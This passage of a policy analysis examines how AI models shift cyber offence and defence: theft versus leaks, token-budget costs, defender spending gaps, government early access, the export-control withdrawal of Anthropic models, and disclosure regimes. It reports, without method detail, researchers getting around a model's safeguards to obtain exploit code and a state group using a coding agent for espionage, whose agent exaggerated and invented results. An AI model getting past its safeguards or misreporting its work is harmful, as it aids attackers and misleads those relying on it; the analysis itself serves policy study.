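| Only chosen defenders have the model | 6 | 21 |
| A thief secretly has it too | 16 | 56 |
| Everyone has it after a public leak, and uses it | 16 | 16 |

The chosen defender is equally exposed in the last two rows, but the excluded defender has 56 usable flaws after a secret theft, compared with 16 after a leak.

When a theft stays secret, people also make the wrong plans. If a developer promised its partners a six-month head start and a spy copied the weights after two months, the partners would keep scheduling repairs as if they had four months left. Had they known, they might have disconnected exposed servers or shipped emergency patches. The developer would also keep turning away smaller defenders, even though the restriction no longer delayed the spy. After a public leak, everyone would at least know that the head start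 was over.

The theft of a model would be hard to detect from attacks, because an exploit doesn't show which model helped to write it. A developer could check whether attackers had started using unpublished flaws that its model had found. Even if they had, they might have found those flaws with another model, since different groups already find the same flaws in Linux.

A public leak could cause more break-ins overall than a secret theft, even though a secret theft does more to weaken the claim that defenders are ahead. The table assumes that excluded defenders use the leaked model, but a school with no security staff would still have 56 usable flaws after a leak. Thousands of criminals could then look for those flaws, instead of one spy agency. A spy agency may also use a stolen model sparingly to avoid revealing the theft.

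The thief's advantage lasts until others catch up. Someone who secretly copied Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have had a lead of about four months before everyone could download GLM-5.3.

A developer that discovers a theft could shorten this period by warning its partners immediately and letting more defenders use the hosted model. The developer would have less reason to publish the weights, because most criminals would still lack them.

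## Gaps in computing power

Someone who steals or downloads a model still has to run it, as does a defender with legitimate access. This takes specialized chips, which users either own or pay for by the token. Two sides with the same model can get different results if one can afford more or longer attempts.

### What extra spending buys

An AI agent working on a security task reads some code, tries something, looks at the result and tries again. Each step uses tokens, and the attempt fails if the budget runs out before the agent finishes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8 percent of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens.

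AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5 percent of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30 percent with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings of the token budget. If all doublings add the same amount, each adds about 5.4 points, and a side with ten times the budget is ahead by about 18 points, whether the two budgets are $1 and $10 or $100 and $1,000. If the trend continued, going from 30 to 90 percent would take more than 2,000 times as many tokens.

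A small token budget limits AI most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. No model finished The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the longest tasks that the best models could do with 80 percent reliability went from about 2 hours of human work to 14. Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones, so the gap between rich and poor users of the same model may widen as models improve.

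A user can also spend the money on several separate attempts. If each has a 20 percent chance of success and they are independent, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that separate attempts helped least on tasks where the agent works in a computer environment and builds on its earlier steps. Breaking into a network is that kind of task, so one long attempt may work better than several short ones.

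Extra computing power helps most when the agent can check its own work. An attacker's agent can run an exploit and see whether it succeeds. A defender's agent can test a patch too, but problems the patch causes for customers may not show up for weeks, and it may never become clear whether an alarm the agent dismissed was real. This could make extra computing power somewhat more useful to attackers, although nobody seems to have measured the difference.

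Computing power can also partly make up for a weaker model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, estimates that a developer who cuts training computation to a tenth needs about 25 times as much computation at run time to get the same performance. A government that can't get the newest model but has plenty of chips could therefore close some of the gap, but not all of it, because every model stops improving beyond some amount of run-time computation, and the models with more training did better at any given amount.

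### The price of a simulated attack

In July 2026 AISI estimated what it costs to run several models on a simulated network attack with a budget of 100 million tokens. The last column shows how many runs $10,000 would buy.

| Model | Cost of one run | Runs for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed) | About $85 | About 118 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | About $46 | About 217 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | About 8,400 |

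More runs don't guarantee a success, though. On average, none of these models reached the end of The Last Ones. If the attack includes a step that DeepSeek V4-Pro can't do, all 8,400 runs will fail at that step. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finishing on each run, 8,400 runs should produce about eight successes. An Opus run costs 71 times as much, so Opus costs less per success if it succeeds more than 71 times as often.

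Irregular has proposed dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed, which is a more useful measure than the cost of a run. AISI calculated something close to this for tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. For work that the cheaper model can do reliably, its lower price helps whichever side uses it. The comparison leaves out tasks that only the more expensive model can solve, and those may include the ones that decide whether an attack succeeds.

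An attacker also may not be able to make thousands of attempts on a real company, because its security team may notice an early failure and block the rest. Cheap runs will therefore probably help attackers more with finding flaws in widely available software, which they can search 8,400 times on their own computers, than with moving through a monitored network.

The dollar figures are estimates. AISI used the developers' advertised prices for the open-weight models but ran them through other companies, so its real costs may have been different. Commey adds that the figures leave out the costs of chips, staff, getting access to a target and repairing what the model finds. Defenders bear the repair costs. A small company and a criminal could both afford the same $1.19 run on the company's network, but the company might then need an engineer for a week to fix what the run found.

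### One weak point or the whole system

Until recently, most automated security tools cost almost nothing to run. A company that had bought a virus scanner could run it on ten thousand computers for about the same computing cost as on one. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the US think tank CNAS, Withers (2025) argues that this has helped defenders, who have much more to cover than attackers do, and that frontier AI could end this advantage.

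The strongest AI tools need a lot of computation each time they run, so a defender's bill grows with the amount of code and the number of machines to protect. An attacker can choose a small part of the system and spend heavily on it. Withers concludes that defenders may become unable to afford the best AI everywhere, while attackers can still afford to use it on their chosen targets. Hiring human experts has always had this problem, since nobody can afford to have one examine every line of code.

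An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A company has 1,000 programs, and one attempt to find flaws in a program costs $10, about what AISI's average attempt cost with a limit of 50 million tokens. Each attempt has a 10 percent chance of finding any given flaw. The company has $10,000, enough for one attempt per program, so it finds 10 percent of the flaws. An attacker with only $500 picks five programs and makes ten attempts on each, which finds 65 percent of their flaws. About 59 percent of all flaws in those five programs are then known to the attacker but not to the company, although the company spent 20 times as much.

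If outsiders can reach only 100 of the company's programs, it could do better with the same money by making ten attempts on each of those and leaving the rest for later. It would then find 65 percent of the flaws in those programs, and the share that the attacker finds and the company misses would fall to 23 percent. This depends on the company knowing which programs outsiders can reach, and many organizations don't know this.

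Monitoring has a similar cost problem. If a company gets 10,000 alarms a day and an AI model spends 10 cents on each, checking them all costs $365,000 a year. An attack may trigger only a few real alarms, and the attacker can raise the bill by triggering false ones. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* predicts that the number of alarms will overwhelm security teams early on, and notes that defenders have to review every change and investigate every incident, while attackers can concentrate on the weakest point. A company can reduce the cost by having a cheap model screen the alarms and pass only the suspicious ones to an expensive model, but an attacker then has to fool only the cheap model.

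Three things weaken the argument. First, defenders can share the cost of searching widely used software for vulnerabilities. If Microsoft spends $1 million searching Windows, the cost per customer is tiny, and every customer gets the patches. Second, once a company has searched its code thoroughly, it can mostly limit later searches to the changes, although a stronger model is a reason to search the old code again. Third, a defender may not need the best model to make progress. When AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in a copy of one of its own systems, every model found something worth fixing. This suggests that many organizations could improve their security before cost became the main obstacle, though it doesn't show that a cheap search would find what a determined attacker finds.

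Withers expects AI to favor defenders slightly for now. He says he gave more space to the possibility that it will favor attackers because that would be so destabilizing, not because the evidence for it is stronger. How much this possibility matters will depend on how far the best tools keep improving with more spending, and he thinks the danger comes mainly from well-funded attackers.

Withers disagrees with more optimistic writers mainly about whether spending more eventually stops helping. If $100 were enough to find nearly every flaw in a program, an attacker who spent $10,000 would gain almost nothing from the extra money. Withers doubts that this point is close, because complex software contains so many flaws that stronger tools will keep finding more.

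### Old capabilities get cheaper while new ones stay expensive

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why falling costs don't necessarily close the gap between large and small users. The paper examines the cost of training models, which falls as chips get cheaper and developers find methods that need less computation. Training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

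A fall in training costs has an access effect, because more people can afford a given level of performance. It also has a performance effect, because people who spend as much as before get better performance. Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability costs $100 million, and a large laboratory is the first to afford it. When the cost falls to $1 million, ordinary companies can train a model with the same capability, and at $10,000 individuals can too. By then the laboratory can train a much stronger model for $100 million, so it is usually the first to discover new capabilities.

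Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could defend others by using their stronger models to find flaws before people with weaker models can exploit them, as Anthropic later tried to do with Project Glasswing. Even if models stopped improving, these developers could keep some advantage by running more copies or running them faster. But the performance effect helps whoever spends the most, which could be a government preparing an attack. Pilz and colleagues also warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, even a much better model may not be enough to defend against a weaker one.

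Much the same reasoning applies to the cost of running models, which has also fallen fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, math and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and late 2025. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues' figures are lower partly because they priced the whole test rather than each token, and newer models use more tokens. Prices were still falling in September 2026, when *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that cheaper tokens were worrying investors.

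The price of hacking skill may be falling even faster, judging by AISI's figures. On the short tasks that both models solved reliably, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about one forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5, which was only five months older. This comparison covers only one pair of models and uses advertised prices.

But Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the tests stayed flat or rose over the same period, because people wanted the best results and the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. People pay much less each year only if they are content with last year's performance.

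As prices fall, a defender with less money than an attacker can eventually afford the same search. If the attacker spends *k* times as much per program as the defender, and the price of the same search falls by a factor of *r* each year, the defender can afford the attacker's search after ln(*k*)/ln(*r*) years.

| Attacker's spending per program | Wait if prices fall 5 times a year | Wait if prices fall 10 times a year |
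|---|---|---|
| 2 times the defender's | 5 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 12 months |
| 100 times | 34 months | 24 months |

Falling prices make the outlook for defenders better than Withers's argument alone suggests, because a search that only a rich attacker can afford today will be within an ordinary company's budget in a year or two. But the attacker can use the flaws it finds in the meantime, and by the time the defender can afford the same search, the attacker will be able to buy a better one for what the first one cost. Lower prices also make more small organizations worth attacking.

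### Downloading a model and running it

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 for anyone to download, but few people own the equipment to run it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. It uses only a small part of the weights for each token, but the part it uses changes from token to token, so the chips have to hold nearly all of the weights in memory. Storing the weights alone would take about 65 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each.

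In its Kimi K3 announcement, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run the model efficiently, but this is not a minimum. The chipmaker AMD (2026) ran it on eight of its data center chips, each with 288 gigabytes of memory, and checked that it answered a set of math problems properly, but made no claims about speed. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's deployment report, describes running it on 16 older Nvidia chips. A university or a medium-sized company could afford such a system, but a school or a volunteer programmer probably couldn't.

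They could rent the model instead. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 for input that its system has recently processed and $15 for output. Agents constantly reread the same material, so most of their input is billed at the $0.30 rate. A run with 90 million tokens of repeated input, 9 million of new input and 1 million of output would cost $69, far less than buying one of the chips.

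But renting loses some of the advantages of open weights. A hosting company can keep records, apply filters and close accounts, which hinders criminals and sometimes defenders. A hospital that had to rent a model would also have to send its attack records to the hosting company. Hugging Face avoided this by running GLM-5.2 itself. Attackers can rent under a false name or break into a company that has chips, and a government can use its own data centers.

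Smaller models need much less equipment. Commey notes that the larger version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025, runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller version needs only 16. Both are well behind the current frontier. A group that can't run or rent the best open-weight model may therefore be further behind closed models than the four to seven months AISI estimates, because that estimate compares models and not the people who use them.

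### Who owns the chips

Saxe argues for the defenders partly on the grounds that they have far more GPUs than attackers. This is very likely true in total. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. No criminal group could spend close to that much.

But chips protect a hospital only if somebody uses them to protect it. AI companies use most of theirs to train models and serve customers, some of whom are attackers. The usage credits that Anthropic promised to Glasswing's members, up to $100 million, are worth about 1 percent of what it spent on computing in that one quarter. (The comparison is rough, because credits are valued at customer prices and not at Anthropic's own cost.)

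Some major targets also own many chips, and Saxe's claim fits them well. Google and Microsoft can search their own products for flaws with far more computing power than most attackers have. A hospital that uses Microsoft's email gets some of this protection without owning any chips.

A hospital gets much less protection for the systems it runs itself than for software like Windows. When Microsoft searches Windows for flaws, it won't find an old server that the hospital left open to the internet, or determine whether an alarm at 3 a.m. was real. The hospital has to pay for that work, either directly or through a security company that spreads the cost of chips and staff over many clients. Its attackers may be criminals with a few hundred dollars to spend on the attack or a foreign government with its own data centers. The total number of chips that defenders have is a poor guide to how the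 hospital would fare against either.

A better test of Saxe's claim would compare the computing power spent on protecting each organization with the amount spent on attacking it. Nobody seems to have published such figures, and totals can mislead. Suppose 10 million organizations together spend $1 billion on AI for security, an average of $100 each, and attackers spend $10 million on 10,000 targets, or $1,000 each. Defenders spend 100 times as much as attackers overall, but attackers spend 10 times as much on each target as the average organization spends on defense. If the defenders instead pooled half their money to look for flaws in software they all use, each would benefit from $500 million of work on that software but would have an average of only $50 left for everything else.

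## Governments that get or control access first

Governments both defend and attack computer systems, so early access to a strong AI model can help them do either. The US National Security Agency (NSA), for example, protects American military and intelligence systems and also spies on foreign networks. If its staff find a flaw in Windows, they can tell Microsoft, which can release a patch that protects everyone who installs it, or they can keep the flaw secret and use it to get into foreign computers. A government may also decide who else can use an AI model that finds such flaws.

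### Thirty days ahead of other partners

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access to AI models. Officials use classified tests to measure a model's hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides whether the model is strong enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".

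The wording of the order gives the government access before the defenders chosen as trusted partners, although PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* described the government's access as coming 30 days before public release. Under such an arrangement, Apple and the Linux Foundation might have waited a month longer for Mythos Preview. The government also helps choose the trusted partners.

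Commey's method gives a rough estimate of the risk created by the month's delay. If attackers take six months on average to find a substitute, counting from the day the government gets the model, there is a 15 percent chance that they have one before the trusted partners start work. The government can lower that risk by taking less than the full 30 days.

The order also has provisions that could help weaker defenders. It directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get. It calls for a vulnerability clearinghouse, which the White House launched in July as Gold Eagle.

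Little is publicly known about how the government has used early access. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, citing The Economist, reports that from April, government specialists had limited use of Mythos to look for vulnerabilities. In late June, Anthropic promised designated agencies earlier access to its most important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing.

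OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how the government can affect a release without a formal order. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it started with a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report that the administration approved a broad launch on July 8. The request delayed ordinary users' access by at least 12 days.

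The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but kept it secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

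Without the framework, outsiders can't tell how many models the government has received early, how long it kept them to itself, or what officials did with any flaws they found. The order mentions limits on how the government may use a model but doesn't say what they are. Officials could use a month of early access to repair hospital software or to prepare to break into another country's ministries.

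### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power to restrict access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that a letter from the department required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model.

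The US government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day.

Commerce had sent similar letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Such letters let the department impose a license requirement on one company without the usual public rule-making. But this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Rozenshtein thought the legal basis plausible but unsettled, because a foreigner's remote use of American software has not usually counted as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would extend export-control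 law to such use.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass gave users a working "cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic, however, described the vulnerabilities as minor.

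Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company repeated the work in Amazon's report with weaker models. Several could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If these tests are right, the order did not stop attackers from doing anything described in Amazon's report, because they could get the same help from other models.

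Officials may have worried more about what the next bypass would reveal. According to a Defence Industry Europe headline, Mythos 5 had broken into NSA systems in controlled tests, which would explain their alarm. The head of the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, quoted by S&P Global, said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. The government hasn't published that evaluation, so outsiders can compare only its conclusion with Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic had an interest in getting its product back.

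On June 26 the Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on procedures for future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

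### What defenders lost

The immediate loss was probably small for most defenders. Anthropic's other models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available. Fable 5's filters already blocked much security work, and the partners with Mythos 5 had been using it for only three days. But companies that had built Fable 5 into their daily work had to stop mid-task, and those that used it through large cloud platforms lost it at the same time. Nobody seems to have counted how many repairs this delayed.

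Foreign defenders waited longer than American ones to regain Mythos 5, the stronger model. American institutions began to get it back after two weeks. On June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to the rest of its partners, both American and foreign. A French bank could still install patches that came from American firms' use of Mythos 5, but it couldn't use the model to examine software that only the bank used.

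In the European Union, access was uncertain even before the order. The European Commission confirmed on June 1 that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos. Leodex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not yet have working access in early June and was still negotiating on June 18. Accounts conflict on whether ENISA had working access, so the order may have interrupted the agency's work or only its negotiations.

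The models returned with a new Anthropic filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's account, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a program's code and fix its flaws. Defenders do this every day, so the models became less useful to some of them.

Nationality is also a poor way to separate attackers from defenders on an internet service. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that export controls normally depend on serial numbers, storage sites and inspections, while a person can open an AI account with little more than an email address. A spy can get around a nationality rule by pretending to be American, while a foreign hospital that follows the law loses access. Anthropic avoided this unfairness by shutting out everyone, including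 American defenders.

### How state attackers have used AI

The harm from cutting off foreign defenders depends partly on what their attackers can use. The best-documented case of attackers using AI is still the 2025 espionage campaign that a group linked to the Chinese state ran with Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic detected it that September and published a report in November. The agent searched for weaknesses, exploited them, collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data.

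Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the attackers' tools were mostly open-source and unsophisticated, but that the scale and coordination were new. The model also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so people had to check its work. The case is good evidence that a state group could get past a commercial model's safeguards and hand over most of an operation to it, but it doesn't show that the group needed AI to get into any of the networks. The main account also comes from the company whose product the attackers used, and nobody has independently confirmed the break-ins.

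Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported in July 2025 that it had found malicious software called LameHug in emails to Ukrainian officials. The program sent written instructions to Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model hosted on Hugging Face, and received computer commands for collecting information and documents. CERT-UA linked the software, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence.

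Qwen's part in this attack was modest, because a competent programmer could have written the same commands in advance. But the two cases together show that state attackers have used both closed and open-weight AI in real operations. Neither case shows that the attackers had a better model than the defenders, or that AI determined the outcome.

Public evidence probably misses the most capable users. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign because the attackers used its service. A state that runs a downloaded or stolen model in its own data centers leaves no record with an AI company. AI providers are also unlikely to report American agencies' authorized operations as misuse.

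### Countries that can be cut off

Woodward and Rogoyski's August 2026 article is about countries that depend on other countries' frontier models. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run such models. Everyone else mostly rents them, and the June withdrawal showed that a foreign government can cut off access within hours. Attackers can still use false accounts or open-weight models, so a country can face attackers who have AI close to the frontier while its own defenders have lost access to frontier models.

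A fallback could help a lot. In the earlier example of a system with 100 flaws, losing the stronger model raised the number of flaws that attackers could use from 16 to 56. If the defenders switched to an older open-weight model that finds 60 percent of the flaws, the number would be 32. The country is worse off than before, but much better off than with no fallback. (The percentages are invented, and someone still has to repair what the model finds.)

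Woodward and Rogoyski think nearly all of these countries could not train a frontier model at home. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster needs roughly 130 to 180. They recommend that governments instead store the weights of good open models, keep enough chips at home to run them, and practice switching to them. They estimate that this computing capacity would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

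Downloading the weights in advance matters because governments may restrict open models too. In July, the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. China could also stop its companies from publishing future ones. A stored copy would keep working in either case, although it would gradually fall behind the models attackers use.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that even a control that eventually fails can shut a country out for months, and that AI can improve a lot in that time. They are replying to the objection that models leak and spread too easily for any government to keep them from other countries for long. The lag of open-weight models in cybersecurity supports their argument, as does how quickly OpenAI's models became able to solve AISI's hardest simulated network.

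Another objection is that the June withdrawal was a single dispute that lasted 19 days. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge generalizing from one case, but they expect governments to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. The limited release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later gives this some support because it involved a second company and didn't require a formal order.

They also concede that, for a country with little money, basic security such as patching and careful handling of passwords almost certainly buys more protection than training a model. Hospitals that install patches months late have a bigger problem than losing access to a frontier model. That loss matters most to countries such as Britain or France, whose skilled defenders could have acted on what the model found.

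Withdrawing access may also hurt the country that orders it. When the United States kept the power to deny GPS to others, Europe built its own satellite navigation system, even though the two had been allies for decades. Some European lawmakers called the June order a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI. Each such order gives foreign customers another reason to choose models that Washington can't turn off, including Chinese ones.

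### Flaws the US government keeps

A government can also weaken defenders by finding a security flaw and telling nobody. The United States decides whether to disclose such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a board of representatives from about ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, Homeland Security, the CIA and the Department of Defense. The NSA administers the process.

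The board considers how many people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these against the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement or military operations. Members try to agree, and vote if they can't. If they choose disclosure, the government normally tells the vendor within seven business days. If they keep the flaw secret, they reconsider that decision every year.

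Agreements with foreign governments or private companies can keep a flaw out of the process. The first public figures, for 2023, showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws, 10 of which it had reviewed in earlier years. They didn't include the number of flaws it kept secret.

EternalBlue is the best-known example of the harm that can follow when a government keeps a software flaw secret. The NSA used this Windows exploit for years without telling Microsoft about the flaw behind it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a month later a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to spread around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The hospitals could have installed the patch, so the NSA's silence was not the only cause, but earlier disclosure would have given them years to do so instead of two months.

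AI makes it riskier to keep a flaw secret because other people are more likely to find it. In 2017 RAND researchers studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of such flaws within a year. If AI raised that rate to 5.7 percent a month, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within a year would be about 51 percent. The duplicate reports that Linux maintainers receive suggest the 2017 estimate is much too low for code that many people search with AI.

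A higher rate of rediscovery strengthens the case for disclosing flaws, since the spies' advantage ends sooner and the danger to everyone else grows. But it could also tempt an agency to use a flaw quickly, before someone repairs it. A board of senior officials would also find it very hard to consider each flaw carefully if government staff with early access found them at anything like the rate Anthropic does.

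It is also unclear whether the process applies to flaws that officials find by using an AI model before its release. The 2017 rules cover newly discovered flaws however an agency finds them, which suggests that it does. But early access comes with confidentiality terms, and the rules make an exception for agreements with private companies. Publishing those terms would show whether the process applies.

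### China's two-day rule

China's government gets much of its information about security flaws from vendors. Since September 1, 2021, a regulation has required companies that supply software and network equipment in China to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. They must also repair the flaw promptly and tell users how to protect themselves. Researchers generally can't publish details of a flaw before a patch exists, or share unpublished details with foreign organizations other than the product's maker.

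The rule can help defenders because it pushes vendors to fix flaws, and a ministry that learns of a serious flaw early can warn power companies and banks. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to report quickly, but only vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting and severe security incidents.

Two days is usually far too short to finish a patch, so the ministry learns of flaws while they can still be exploited. Suppose a vendor finds 10 flaws a month and takes 60 days to repair each one. At any time, the ministry knows of nearly 20 unpatched flaws in that vendor's products. If AI doubles the vendor's discoveries without speeding up repairs, that number doubles too. Better AI for defenders would then give the state more flaws to exploit, even if the state had no AI of its own.

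Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with other government bodies, and traced a route from those bodies to China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably contributed to a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of zero-days. Both accounts are consistent with spies using vendors' reports, but neither links a particular vendor's report to an attack. Better AI could also have made such a link harder to prove by 2026, because the hackers might have used it to find the flaw themselves.

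China has shown that it expects early notice of software flaws. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program, to the Apache project that maintained the program. Defenders elsewhere would recommend doing this, because the maintainers could write the patch. The next month China's industry ministry suspended a security partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the authorities.

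The American process and the Chinese rule create different risks. In the United States, a vendor that finds a flaw in its own product can usually repair it without telling the government, so the main concern is flaws that agencies find and don't disclose. Early access to AI models adds to this risk by helping agencies find flaws on their own. In China, the ministry learns about flaws while vendors are still trying to repair them, so it will learn about more flaws if vendors use AI to find them.

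### The case for putting the state first

Governments have some good reasons to get or control access first. They are responsible for systems whose failure could hurt millions of people, such as military networks and power grids. They also know things about foreign attackers that they can't share with an AI company, so their testers may notice dangers that the company's own staff would miss. If a model could help someone shut down a power grid, officials may need to stop its release before a court or legislature has time to act.

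On June 30, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The comparison supports strict control, but unlike nuclear weapons, these models can also help defenders fix vulnerable systems. Withholding a model from a hospital, for example, can leave flaws in its servers for attackers to find.

The government also doesn't need exclusive access to test a model, since officials could test it while chosen companies use it to repair their software. Delaying the companies' access makes more sense if the developer hasn't secured the model properly. A few outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and government testers might have caught the weakness first. But such a security check could take much less than 30 days, and it gives officials no reason to search other people's software for flaws they might keep secret.

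Critics of the June order mostly don't object to the government having an emergency power. Anthropic says officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and strong critic of the administration, accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require public disclosure and court review. It worries about favoritism, because a president who secretly chooses the trusted partners could give a new model to one political party before an election or hold back a rival company's product.

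These safeguards would do less for foreign defenders, who don't vote in American elections and may have no standing in American courts. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that governments agree in advance on published criteria for restricting access, notice before withdrawing it, and exemptions for allied cybersecurity agencies, operators of essential services and teams responding to attacks. Such an exemption would have let a British hospital's security team keep using a restricted model in June while the government investigated. It would have worked only if Anthropic had already checked who the team was, because the company couldn't do that on the evening the letter arrived.
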